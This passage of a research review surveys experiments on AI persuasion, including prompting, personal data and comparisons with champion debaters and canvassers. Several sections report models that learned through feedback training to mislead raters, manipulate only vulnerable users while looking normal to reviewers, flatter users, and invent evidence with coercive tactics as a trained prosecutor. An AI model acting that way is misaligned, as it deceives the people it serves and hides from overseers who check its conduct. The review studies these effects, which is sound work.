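A user can make a model more persuasive without any training by giving it better instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave each model one of eight prompts. The plainest told it only to be as persuasive as possible, and produced an average effect of 8.34 points. The prompt that asked for plenty of facts and evidence produced 10.60. (The difference between these averages is 2.26 points. The 2.29 in the table comes from comparing the two prompts directly within each experiment.)

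That gain is almost the same as the reward model's gain for the Llama models, but the reward model took tens of thousands of conversations to train, while the instruction required no training. A good prompt is therefore worth testing before training a model to persuade. The two gains can add up, since the researchers tested the reward model across all eight prompts.

The second-best prompt was far behind, beating the plain request by 1.37 points. A prompt that described all the strategies and let the model choose among them also did less well than telling it to use facts. Apparently, the models either couldn't identify the most effective strategy or couldn't carry out the one they chose as effectively.

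Two of the prompts, moral reframing and deep canvassing, did worse than the plain request. Moral reframing means presenting a policy in terms of the listener's own values, for example defending environmental protection as patriotic. The deep canvassing prompt told the model to draw out the listener's views before offering arguments. Deep canvassing has reduced prejudice in doorstep conversations, and this study was a limited test of it. The conversations averaged nine minutes, so time spent on questions left less for arguments. A language model also has no personal experiences to share, and canvassers use the method mostly on attitudes towards groups of people, whereas many of the study's issues were ordinary policy questions. The result shows that this instruction worked poorly for these models, but it doesn't show that listening fails to persuade.

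The best prompt also depends on the goal, since prompts that asked for facts about the issue were the least effective at winning signatures in the petition experiments.

### Personal data

Many people worry that AI systems will use personal data to find the argument that works best on each individual. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of personalizing arguments. In the first experiment, they gave the model a prompt with the listener's starting attitude and written explanation of it. In the second, they fine-tuned models on conversations, about half of which came with personal information. In the second and third, they gave the information to the reward model so that it could choose replies to suit the listener. For the two training methods, the information also covered the listener's age, gender, education, ideology, party, political knowledge, trust in AI, confidence in their view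 and how much the issue mattered to them.

On average, these methods added 0.43 percentage points (0.22 to 0.64), and none added more than 1. One possible reason the effect is small is that the comparison models could also adapt to the listener, because people reveal their concerns as they talk. Personal data would then add only information the model would have picked up within a few messages.

A well-known experiment seems to contradict this. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received six facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. With those facts, GPT-4 had 81.2% higher odds than a human opponent of getting participants to agree more with its side (95% confidence interval 26.0% to 160.7%).

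An 81.2% increase in odds is smaller than it sounds. If a human opponent brought 30 in 100 people to a given level of agreement, the AI would bring about 44. More importantly, the figure compares GPT-4 with personal data to people without it, so it combines the benefit of the data with the benefit of using GPT-4 instead of a person. Without personal data, GPT-4's lead over people was smaller and could have been chance. This is weak evidence that the data helped, and it doesn't show by how much. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this directly, with far more participants, by comparing AI persuaders with and without personal data.

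The debate format may matter too. Salvi and colleagues randomly assigned participants a side to defend in timed opening, rebuttal and conclusion stages. Someone arguing for an assigned position reveals less about what they think, so background facts about them could help their opponent more than in an ordinary chat.

Personal data could also help more with single messages, where the writer can't learn from the reader's replies. Dalmiere and colleagues describe four experiments from 2024, with 1,788 participants, in which messages that ChatGPT had tailored to the reader were more influential than untailored ones. The topics included exercise, the environment and charitable giving.

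Campaigns may get more from personal data by using it to choose whom to talk to, much as Working America chose which voters its canvassers would visit.

Combining the best options produces a much larger effect than any one of them. Hackenburg and colleagues used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations whose combination of AI model, prompt, post-training and personal data was predicted to be most persuasive. Those conversations moved listeners by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. Among listeners who had disagreed at the start, the shifts were 26.5 and 15.2 points.

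### Learning to seem right

The models discussed so far were told to persuade, but a model might also learn to persuade by accident, because developers commonly train assistants on human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward comes from people's ratings of a model's answers, usually through a reward model that predicts those ratings. If the raters can't tell whether an answer is right, the assistant can earn more reward by making its answers seem right.

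Suppose that half of a model's answers are right, and that raters approve 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Overall approval is 60%. If training makes the model right 60% of the time, approval rises to 64%. If training instead makes the wrong answers more convincing, so that raters approve 60% of them, approval rises to 70%, even though the model has learned nothing about the subject. Reinforcement learning favours whichever change earns more reward, and making a wrong answer more convincing may be easier than finding the right one.

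In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues showed that models became more persuasive to human raters even though nobody had asked the models to mislead anyone. The team trained models to answer questions about long texts and to write computer programs, and gave people a few minutes to judge each answer. After training, people approved more answers, but the models were not correct more often. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points for the questions and 18.3 for the programs. The models had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and to write faulty programs that were harder to check.

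This counts as persuasion in the sense used here, because the raters came to hold beliefs they would not otherwise have had. But the models were small by current standards, and the raters were short of time. The effect would probably be smaller if raters had more time or better tools, although it could grow again as models take on work that people find harder to check.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied a related danger in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained models to get good ratings from simulated users in settings such as therapy and booking travel. Some users were easy to influence and gave good ratings to harmful answers, such as encouragement to keep taking drugs. The models learned to manipulate these users, even when only 2% of users were easy to influence, and behaved normally with everyone else.

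A model that manipulated everyone would lose reward from the 98% of users who are not vulnerable. It earns more if it can recognise the vulnerable 2% from what they write and manipulate only them. Its behaviour then looks fine on average, so a developer who checks a random sample of conversations could easily miss the problem. Adding safety data or a judge model during training sometimes helped, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. Language models played the users, so the experiment shows that this kind of reward can teach targeted manipulation, but it does not measure how often real users would be harmed.

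More recent evidence comes from developers' own tests. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) describes a model that learned partly from human feedback and was penalised when a judge model detected undesirable behaviour such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Some results were better than those of earlier models. Misleading hints from a user changed the model's answers 4% of the time, down from 7% for Grok 4, and it went along with users' delusions in 2% of tests, compared with 8% for Grok 4.1.

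A different test showed no improvement. xAI asked each question twice, with the user expressing opposite beliefs, such as that aliens are real or that they aren't. Grok 4.20's answers differed substantially in 35% of pairs, almost the same as Grok 4's 36%. (The figure was 38% for a version that uses several copies of the model at once.) The penalty may have removed the most obvious flattery without changing a more general tendency to fit answers to the user. Agreeing with users could strengthen beliefs they already hold, though that is different from changing their minds.

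Google's newest results are harder to interpret. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi criticises the company's safety report for changing which earlier model it uses for comparison so that the new one always looks better, and gives sycophancy as the clearest example. Neither company's tests isolate the effect of training on approval or check, as Wen and colleagues did, whether people accept more wrong answers. Rates of sycophancy can therefore fall while wrong answers become more convincing.

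### Are newer models more persuasive?

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) provides the best evidence on successive models from one developer. In a study of 610 people in the UK, some talked to a model instructed to persuade them and given a list of manipulative techniques it could use, while others read cards with common arguments. Both Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro were more persuasive than the cards on most measures of belief and behaviour, but the study found no detectable difference between the two models.

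The study was too small to rule out a useful improvement. The persuasion condition reportedly had 421 participants. Even if that many people had talked to each model, and half of them had changed their minds, the margin of error on the difference between models would be about 7 percentage points.

Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative language more often than its predecessor, even when its only instruction was to help a user reach a decision. Google DeepMind saw no sign that this made the model more effective. The company compares such results with a threshold for models that could substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. Google DeepMind (2026) still describes this threshold as exploratory. Gemini 3 Pro did not come near the level that would have triggered an alert.

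Other developers use tests that involve no people. xAI reports results on MakeMeSay, a game in which one model tries to get another to say a secret word without using it first. Grok 4 won 13% of games and Grok 4.20 won 8%, and xAI concludes that the newer model poses no significant risk from advanced persuasion. But Grok 4.20 was one of the six models that Hackenburg and colleagues used in their 2026 experiments, where the AI persuaders as a group beat champion debaters and professional canvassers. MakeMeSay therefore seems to be a poor measure of how well a model can change a person's mind on a policy.

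Those experiments are the best source on models from 2026. The AI persuaders moved attitudes by an average of 13.9 points in the first two studies, more than the 10.6 that models achieved with a similar prompt in the *Science* study. The difference isn't clear evidence of progress, because the conversations were longer (a median of 14 minutes) and debaters had chosen ten issues that they expected to argue well. Within the experiments, where the comparison is fairer, Claude Opus 4.6 consistently did best in a group that also included GPT-4o, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

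Older studies disagree partly because they used different models. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, describes a 2025 meta-analysis of seven studies in which AI was on average about as persuasive as people. Most of the variation between studies came from which model they used, whether it held a conversation or wrote a single message, and the topic.

Models' willingness to persuade has changed more clearly than their skill, though not in the same direction for every model. Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, asked models to argue for harmful positions on subjects such as radicalisation and child sexual abuse. Recent GPT and Claude models almost always declined, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request. A developer can evidently train a model to refuse such requests, but refusing them doesn't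 make the model less persuasive on subjects such as taxes or housing.

Linch (2026) argues in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* that AI's persuasive abilities are much less well understood than its abilities in mathematics or cybersecurity. To measure a trend in persuasiveness, researchers would need to do something like randomly assign new listeners to old and new models every few months, keeping the issues, prompt and conversation length the same.

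## Can selected, experienced or coached people match AI persuaders?

In the most demanding test so far, AI models persuaded people better than every group of human persuaders, including champion debaters who had weeks to prepare. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026. (The revised version has the title given earlier, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*.) Debaters matched the AI only after coaching, and only when it had to write as slowly and as briefly as they did.

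### The human teams

The experiments covered 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 listeners. Software randomly paired each listener on arrival with a human persuader, an AI persuader or, in the control group, a chatbot that discussed a neutral topic. The researchers did not tell listeners whether their partner was human, although long replies that arrived in under a second probably revealed many of the AI models.

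The first three experiments used the ten British policy stances that the debaters had chosen, such as abolishing the two-child benefit cap or raising the state pension age. The AI persuaders were commercial models told to rely on facts and evidence, the instruction that had worked best in the *Science* study.

To find the strongest human opponents they could for AI models, Hackenburg and colleagues first ran a three-week tournament in which 1,154 ordinary British adults competed to persuade a separate pool of 2,634 listeners. The competitors held 9,475 conversations, and those with the best estimated effects advanced after each of four rounds. The researchers invited roughly the top 10% to face the AI models, and 87 took part.

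All 56 elite debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four were world champions and 11 were continental champions. The 19 professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

| Group | Pay | Preparation | Persuasive effect (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | £12 an hour, £10 for the top tenth | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
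| Selected laypeople | £24 an hour, bonuses, prizes up to £1,000 | 4 days' notice, 3 hours of practice in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | £30 an hour, bonuses, prizes up to £1,000 | 21 days' notice, 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | £140 an hour, prizes up to £1,000 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The selected laypeople and the debaters earned a bonus for each conversation of £15 multiplied by their effectiveness relative to the AI. Someone half as persuasive as the AI earned £7.50 a conversation, and the average was a little over £8. Lack of effort is therefore unlikely to explain the AI's lead over these groups.

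### Did selection and experience help?

The selected laypeople outperformed the random ones by 2.5 points, but the tournament may not explain the whole difference. The selected group also earned more, knew the issues in advance and had practised on the same platform.

A rough calculation suggests that the tournament was a noisy way to find talent. The finalists had about 13 conversations each. If listeners' final attitudes vary by about 15 points for reasons unrelated to the persuader, as they did in the *Science* study, an average over 13 conversations has a standard error of about 4.2 points (15 ÷ √13). If laypeople's true effects have a standard deviation of 2 points, which is a guess, the top tenth by measured results would truly be only about 1.5 points better than average, because many of them would have been lucky. Money and practice could account for the rest of the finalists' advantage.

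The canvassers had far more experience than the selected laypeople but were only about as persuasive. This fits the earlier evidence that experience alone teaches people little about persuasion. However, the canvassers were used to persuading people by speaking to them and had no practice doing it by text. They had also spent most of their careers raising money, which is a different task from arguing that Britain should keep its monarchy.

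Debaters had the largest effect of the four groups, but their lead over the selected laypeople was 1.1 points and could be due to chance. The debaters had also picked the issues and spent eight paid hours researching them, so the experiment can't show how much their years of debating contributed.

A group's average could hide a few exceptional persuaders, so Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each person in the first two experiments, and two for each debater who returned for coaching. The highest of these 318 estimates was 9.9 points, below the AI models' average of 13.9. The method pulled each estimate towards the group's average, which would make an exceptional persuader look more ordinary. Without that adjustment, three of the 318 estimates were significantly above the AI average, but about 16 would be expected to be by chance if everyone were exactly as good as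 the AI.

The estimated spread in ability among the elite debaters was zero. They must have differed somewhat, but with about 18 conversations per debater, the experiment could not have detected differences of a point or two. The estimate does suggest that none of them was several times as persuasive as the rest.

### Coaching by the AI that won

Forty-three of the debaters returned for a second attempt after eight hours with the coaching tool. They practised against the AI and reviewed their past results. They could also read the AI's instructions and ask what it would have said at any point in an earlier conversation.

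This was the debaters' first feedback on outcomes. Before the first experiment, they had practised on about five people but had not learned how much those listeners' views changed. The coaching also included examples, which had helped in the research on negotiation, and practice against a very strong opponent.

When they argued the same issues again for the same rewards, they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more claims. Their persuasiveness rose by an estimated 1.0 percentage points, but this gain is uncertain (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5), and AI models were still 4.1 points ahead.

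That gain comes from comparing debaters before and after coaching, which the researchers did not randomly assign. By the second attempt, the debaters had also held about 20 more conversations with real listeners and had more time to think about the issues. Either could have made them more persuasive without the tool. On the other hand, debaters who had grown bored with the ten issues may have performed worse, which would hide some of the benefit. The experiment needed a comparison group of debaters who returned without coaching.

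Such a trial would have to be large. If attitudes have a standard deviation of 15 points, an 80% chance of detecting a 1-point gain requires about 3,500 conversations in each group. At 25 conversations per person, that means 140 coached debaters and 140 uncoached ones, and more if debaters differ in ability. There may not be enough elite debaters, but a canvassing organisation could find that many volunteers.

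The outcome feedback was probably too noisy to teach the debaters much. Suppose a debater opened ten conversations with a question and ten with a fact, then compared the average outcomes. The difference between the two averages would have a standard error of about 6.7 points, so an opening that was really 2 points better would often look worse.

The examples may have helped the debaters in some ways but also taught them a style they could not carry out, because the AI wrote 294 words per reply and the debaters wrote 54. Even after coaching, the debaters' messages were only about ten words longer. A coach that had studied what works in 60-word messages might have been more useful.

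### Making the AI write like a person

In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues also slowed down some of the AI persuaders. Their replies took about 92 seconds to arrive and averaged about 51 words, to match those of the debaters in the first experiment.

The delay was easy to impose, but the models followed instructions about length only loosely. The researchers therefore changed the target each day to correct for earlier errors:

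day's target = (debaters' average − share of data collected × model's average so far) / (1 − share of data collected)

For example, if a model had averaged 61 words halfway through the experiment and the debaters' average was 51, its new target would be (51 − 0.5 × 61) / 0.5 = 41 words.

Restricted AI was 4.2 points less persuasive than unrestricted AI (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 5.5) and about as persuasive as the coached debaters (estimated difference 0.0 points, −1.7 to 1.6). Software assigned listeners at random, so this comparison is much more reliable than the one between debaters before and after coaching.

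The tie suggests that the AI models were not much better than coached debaters at choosing what to say in 50 words. Their advantage came from being able to say far more in the same conversation. But the researchers restricted speed and length together, so it isn't clear which restriction mattered. Listeners might lose interest during a minute-and-a-half wait, and a model that normally writes long, structured answers may write short ones poorly.

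In an interview for Falling Walls' *Breaking the Wall of AI Political Persuasion*, Hackenburg calls this restriction "a concrete mitigation labs and regulators can act on". I doubt it would be practical. Few people would want an assistant that took 92 seconds to write a 51-word answer to a tax question, so a company would have to apply the limit only to attempts at persuasion, which are hard to identify automatically. Even the restricted models were as persuasive as coached champions.

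### Does the number of claims explain the gap?

Hackenburg and colleagues think AI models are more persuasive than people because they make more fact-checkable claims per conversation (claim density). Unrestricted AI made about 37 claims per conversation and restricted AI about 12. The logarithm of the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect across the groups of people and AI models.

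The idea comes from the *Science* study. Hackenburg and colleagues found that, across the eight instructions they gave their models, each additional claim was associated with an extra 0.30 percentage points of persuasion (95% interval 0.23 to 0.38). They predicted that AI might overtake even elite human persuaders because it can produce large amounts of information quickly.

The researchers assigned the instructions at random, so the differences in persuasion between them can be attributed to the instructions. But besides changing the number of claims, an instruction to use evidence may make a model more direct, more serious or better organised, and any of these could also make it more persuasive. The correlation between claims and persuasion across instructions was 0.76, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.99, so the strength of the relationship is very uncertain. In a broader analysis of every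 combination of model, training and instruction, claim density explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effects, or 75% among models post-trained by their developers.

Claim density also explains little of the reward model's benefit. Using the reward model to choose replies made the two Llama models 2.32 points more persuasive but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims would account for about 0.35 points, less than a sixth of the gain. The chosen replies presumably made better claims or presented them better.

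The figure of 0.30 points per claim also can't hold for every number of claims. If it did, cutting an AI from 37 claims to 12 would reduce its persuasive effect by 7.5 points, but the actual reduction was 4.2. This makes sense if the thirtieth claim persuades listeners less than the third does.

A rough calculation of my own allows for this by assuming that persuasion rises by the same amount whenever the number of claims grows by the same proportion. It also assumes that the restriction weakened the AI only by reducing its claims:

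points per unit of log claims = 4.2 / ln(37 / 12) ≈ 3.7

predicted gain from coaching = 3.7 × ln(1.54) ≈ 1.6 points

The measured gain from coaching was 1.0 points, and 1.6 is well within its confidence interval. This result is compatible with the claim-density explanation but gives it little support, because the interval also includes zero.

The tie between the restricted AI and the coached debaters is harder to explain. If 1.6 extra claims per conversation was a 54% increase, the debaters went from about 3 claims to about 4.6. The restricted AI made about 12. On the same assumptions, it should have beaten them by about 3.5 points (3.7 × ln(12 / 4.6)), but the confidence interval for their difference rules that out.

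Perhaps people persuade more with each claim. A debater who can make only four or five may pick those that answer the listener's main worry, or spend more of the conversation explaining why they matter. Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether AI still had an advantage after they accounted for the number of claims. When they included restricted AI, they found a remaining gap of 1.4 points, apparently in people's favour, which could be due to chance.

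Another possibility is that the restriction hurt the AI in other ways. The gap between uncoached debaters and unrestricted AI gives a gentler slope, about 1.8 points per unit of log claims (4.6 / ln(37 / 3)). On that slope, the AI would lose only about 2 points by going from 37 claims to 12, roughly half of what it actually lost. The waiting or the cramped messages could account for the rest.

Listeners' ratings are consistent with either account. When the AI was restricted, listeners rated its arguments and how much they had learned about 12 points lower. But their ratings of how understood they felt and how much they enjoyed the conversation also fell, by 6 to 7 points.

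### Taking the facts away

A better test changes one feature of the conversation at a time. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) did this in *Just the Facts* with Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each person described the theory and their reasons for believing it, rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, and discussed it with an AI that argued against it.

In the first experiment, with 1,290 people, the only change that substantially weakened the effect was telling the AI to persuade without evidence, counterarguments or reasoning, though it still said that the theory was false. The AI still persuaded people when the researchers announced in advance that it would try to change their minds, presented the exchange as a debate, or told the AI to inform people instead of persuading them. In the second experiment, replacing the conversation with a single tailored message also worked.

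This strongly suggests that evidence and reasoning matter, at least for beliefs about facts. It is weaker evidence that their quantity matters, because another version of the AI that wrote replies half as long, and so made about a third fewer claims, was not substantially less effective.

That result is compatible with the claim-density explanation. By my rough calculation, losing a third of its claims would reduce an AI's effect by about 1.5 points. Costello and colleagues had planned a sample large enough to detect a halving of the AI's effect, not a drop this small. The cut was also much smaller than in the experiment with debaters, where replies shrank by more than 80% and the number of claims fell by about two-thirds.

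Costello and colleagues suggest that people might be as effective as AI if they could supply comparable evidence, but they did not test any human persuaders. The debaters had eight hours to research ten issues they had chosen and still made only about three claims per conversation, so knowing the facts may not be enough. A person also has to recall the right fact and type it while the listener waits. Giving debaters a searchable set of prepared replies would test whether recall and typing limit them, and would probably help them more than another eight hours of practice.

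### Raising money for charity

In the fourth experiment, canvassers competed with AI at raising money for charity, a task much closer to their job. Their firm had raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. Listeners talked to one of 18 canvassers or to Claude Opus 4.6, typically for ten minutes, and could then give Save the Children any part of a £1 bonus.

In the revised version of Hackenburg and colleagues' paper, listeners who had talked to the AI gave 14.7 percentage points more of the bonus than those who had talked to a canvasser, or about 15p more each. In the first version, the lead was 10.8 points (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 15.1), with the AI 17.2 points above the control group and the canvassers 6.4 points above it. The AI's lead is clear in both versions, but the difference between the two estimates is a reason not to put much weight on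 the exact size of the lead.

Hackenburg has also described the AI as roughly three times as effective as the fundraisers. That ratio is less certain than the AI's lead. In the first version, the interval for the fundraisers' effect ran from 0.0 to 12.8 points, so the true ratio could have been much smaller or far larger.

Claim density does not obviously explain this result. In Hackenburg and colleagues' petition experiments, strategies that made people feel they had learned more also changed their attitudes more (a correlation of 0.85), but did not win more signatures (−0.16). For the donation experiment, the researchers therefore told the AI to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, instead of facts about the issue in general.

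Listeners rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven persuasive approaches the researchers asked about, although the AI had instructions to use only one. The largest differences were in helping people plan how they would donate and in leading them from small commitments to larger ones. People who have just decided to give may rate everything about the conversation more highly, so these ratings can't show what caused the donations.

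The canvassers were again working in an unfamiliar medium. On a doorstep, people have to refuse them face to face and can't end the conversation by closing a chat window. Listeners were also giving away a small bonus they had just received, which is easier than signing up to a monthly payment from their own bank account.

### A lead that shrinks with repetition

AI's advantage depends on the model and the task. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people took a ten-question quiz while chatting with a persuader. Each question had two possible answers, and the persuader argued for either the right or the wrong one, chosen at random. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the answer the persuader had argued for.

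In the main experiment, quiz takers followed Claude 3.5 Sonnet 67.5% of the time and human persuaders 59.9% of the time, a difference of 7.6 points (95% confidence interval 4.7 to 10.6). The difference was 3.5 points when persuaders argued for the right answer and 10.3 points when they argued for the wrong one. Nearly everyone followed both kinds of persuader towards the right answer, which left little room for a difference there.

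The effect on people's quiz scores is a fairer measure because it is calculated against a control group. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. Claude raised the score by 12.2 points when it argued for right answers and lowered it by 15.1 points when it argued for wrong ones. Human persuaders changed it by 7.8 points in each direction.

In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues tested DeepSeek v3 and compared it with the human persuaders from the first, using only the question types that appeared in both experiments. DeepSeek had no clear overall advantage over people. It was ahead by 6.5 points when arguing for wrong answers, but not detectably ahead when arguing for right ones. The quiz takers in the two experiments may have differed, so this comparison is less reliable than the one with Claude.

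Claude's lead over the human persuaders also shrank. It was about 13 points on the first question and fell by about 1 point with each question after that, which would leave a lead of about 4 points by the tenth. The human persuaders' performance stayed level. DeepSeek's lead began at about 7 points and fell at a similar rate.

Most of Claude's decline came on questions where it argued for the wrong answer. After quiz takers had spotted one of its false arguments, they followed it 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. Spotting a human persuader's false argument made almost no difference. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that people learned to distrust the AI. This seems more likely than the alternative, that quiz takers who spot false arguments are more knowledgeable, because that should have produced a similar drop with human persuaders.

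In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, listeners had no easy way to find out that their partner had been wrong. They also discussed a new issue each time, often with a new partner. These conditions matter when comparing AI models with people who deal with the same customers or voters repeatedly.

Liu and colleagues also suggest that the AI had an advantage because it sounded more certain. Claude used words such as "absolutely" and "completely" more often than the human persuaders did, and persuaders who used them more were more successful. Claude also wrote 70 words per question, compared with 14 for the human persuaders, but length no longer clearly predicted success once the researchers analysed it together with other features of the writing.

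Nobody randomised how confidently the persuaders wrote, so certainty may just accompany something else that persuades people. DeepSeek used words expressing certainty even more often than Claude but persuaded people less. Researchers could easily settle the question by telling the same model to make the same claims with and without these words.

The human persuaders in the quiz were ordinary online workers who wrote very little. They had a financial incentive but no training and no particular record of success, so the experiment is weaker evidence about skilled people than Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments are.

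### Typed conversations between strangers

All these contests took place in writing, where AI's speed matters most. In speech, a model can't deliver 300 words in a second, and a person doesn't lose time typing. Hackenburg and colleagues' results with a restricted AI hint that the gap might be smaller in speech, although a model could still recall facts faster than a person.

Human persuaders might also gain from their voice, expression and physical presence. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research that gives little reason to expect a large benefit. Political messages on video were only slightly more persuasive than written ones, and skilled, non-judgemental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive. Neither finding comes from a comparison of experts with AI or from in-person conversations.

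However, a person beat an AI system in a well-known spoken debate in 2019. IBM's Project Debater, a system built for debating, argued in front of an audience that governments should subsidise preschools. Its opponent was Harish Natarajan, a former European debating champion. Support for the machine's side fell from 79% to 62%, while support for Natarajan's rose from 13% to 30%, according to *gradual disempowerment from ai in competitive debating*, an essay by a former competitive debater.

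The machine presented more facts, and 58% of the audience found its content more enriching, against 20% for Natarajan. Yet Natarajan persuaded more of them, so the more admired performance was again not the more persuasive one. But this was a single debate with a system now far out of date, and Natarajan had many more people to win over, because most of the audience began on the machine's side.

The essay also raises the question of what a fair contest would be, since AI wins when both sides have equal time but ties with coached debaters when speed and length are equal. Equal time better reflects what happens when a voter talks to a real chatbot, which would normally reply at full speed. Matching length is a better test of whether the AI is better than a trained person at choosing and wording arguments.

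Debaters may not be the best people to represent human skill at persuasion. Competitions train them partly to score well with judges, who assess arguments under the contest's rules and are supposed to set aside their own opinions. The listeners in these experiments were free to keep theirs.

The experiments included no professional negotiators and no salespeople like those studied in the call centre. This gap matters because the best evidence that training works comes from sales. Salespeople and negotiators may also deal with the same person for months, learn what that person needs, and change the offer as well as the argument. An AI could do some of this too, but the experiments gave neither people nor AIs the chance.

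## Does persuasion training make models less truthful or more manipulative?

A reward for changing minds is the same whether the persuader's claims are true or false. Models trained for such a reward became less truthful in most experiments that measured truthfulness. The change ranged from a couple of percentage points to several invented facts per conversation. The main contrary evidence comes from debates, in which a second model argues the opposite case.

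### Accuracy in the *Science* study

Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 checkable claims from the conversations in the *Science* study. A version of the model with web search then rated each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100, and claims scoring above 50 counted as accurate. On a sample of 198 messages, these ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of two professional fact-checkers.

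| Change | Persuasive effect (pp) | Share of claims that were accurate (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, two Llama models | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| SFT, two Llama models | +0.26 (could be chance) | +4.89 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Instruction to fabricate, large Llama | −0.73 (could be chance) | −2.51 |

Of the two methods of persuasion training, the reward model made the Llama models more persuasive but slightly less accurate, while supervised fine-tuning (SFT) made them more accurate but no more persuasive. Most of the SFT examples came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which was more accurate than the small Llama, so the Llama models may have become more accurate by imitating it.

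The reward model reduced accuracy much less than OpenAI's own post-training did between the two versions of GPT-4o. The newer GPT-4o was also less accurate when the researchers told it to use facts and evidence, with 62% of its claims accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

Persuasiveness and accuracy don't always conflict. Among the open models with the same post-training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate.

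In the 500 conversations with the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training, 29.7% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% on average. These conversations also contained more claims, 22.1 each compared with 5.6. Multiplying these figures gives about 6.6 false claims per conversation instead of 0.9, roughly seven times as many, and about 15.5 true claims instead of 4.7, roughly three times as many.

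### Do the false claims do the persuading?

False claims could be the reason these models persuade, or a by-product of making so many claims. To find out, Hackenburg and colleagues told the large Llama to use fabricated information. The model was no more persuasive than under the ordinary instruction to use facts, which suggests that the false claims are a by-product. But the instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.51 percentage points, so this is a weak test of how well fabrications persuade.

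The researchers also compared all their experimental conditions and found that those with more inaccurate claims were not detectably more persuasive, after accounting for the total number of claims. This fits the idea that a false claim persuades about as well as a true one.

The 2026 experiments with debaters and canvassers gave similar results. Hackenburg and colleagues asked listeners whether their partner had "lied or made things up". The answers were almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). Listeners also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. Across 13 groups of people and AI models, the total number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect and the number of accurate claims for 75%. Thirteen groups are too few to conclude much from that difference, but there is no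 sign that listeners discounted the false claims.

False claims may persuade as well as true ones unless listeners find out that the persuader was wrong, as some of Claude's quiz takers did. If false claims do work as well, training for persuasion won't discourage them.

### A prosecutor that invents evidence

Reinforcement learning (RL) can have a much larger effect on truthfulness. Wei and colleagues' *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* used the Old Bailey trials described earlier because each has a fixed list of evidence. Anything the prosecutor adds to that list is fabricated, so fabrications are easier to count than in an open discussion.

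The persuaders were two small Qwen models with 4 and 8 billion weights. Each played the prosecutor for three rounds, with instructions to be honest. A larger Qwen model played the court and reported its belief in the defendant's guilt after each round. It began at 0.5 in a neutral version and at 0.1 in a sceptical one. The reward for each trial was:

reward = final belief in guilt − starting belief + 0.1 × format score

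The format score only encouraged the model to lay out its answer correctly. Nothing in the formula depended on whether the evidence was real.

After 100 steps of training with GRPO, the smaller persuader's average effect on the sceptical court rose from 0.49 to 0.86, and the larger one's from 0.37 to 0.86. The court started out 10% sure of guilt, so it ended about 96% sure. Over the same period, fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. In a case about a stolen bag of clothes, the trained prosecutor cited a handwritten note that did not exist and "a public-house surveillance video", although the trials date from 1674 to 1913, before video surveillance existed.

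Wei and colleagues also tracked 11 tactics that they classed as misaligned. Four distort the facts, for example by inventing or misrepresenting evidence. The other seven are coercive, such as making threats, misstating the burden of proof or dictating what the listener should believe. The number of misaligned tactics per trial rose by more than 25%. The effect was stronger with the sceptical court, where nearly every trial contained false information by the end of training, compared with 73% with the neutral court.

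The models also made up more when selling a house viewing or giving nutrition advice, tasks they had not been trained on. The larger model's fabrications more than doubled.

The game made lying unusually effective because the court was told that the prosecutor might leave evidence out but that any evidence presented was true. A perfectly rational court that believed this should convict on an invented confession. Real jurors know that lawyers can mislead them, and they also hear from the defence. The experiment shows what a model can learn when its listener assumes its evidence is true, so the sixfold rise is a poor guide to what would happen with more suspicious listeners.

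The same Qwen model that played the court also audited the transcripts for misaligned tactics. It could therefore miss a tactic in the audit that had swayed it as the court, although the auditor had the full list of real evidence and the court did not. People who reviewed 30 transcripts agreed with 95% of the auditor's verdicts, but they could already see those verdicts, which may have influenced them. The 30 transcripts also came only from untrained models and models trained with a penalty for misaligned tactics, so the check left out the models that fabricated most.

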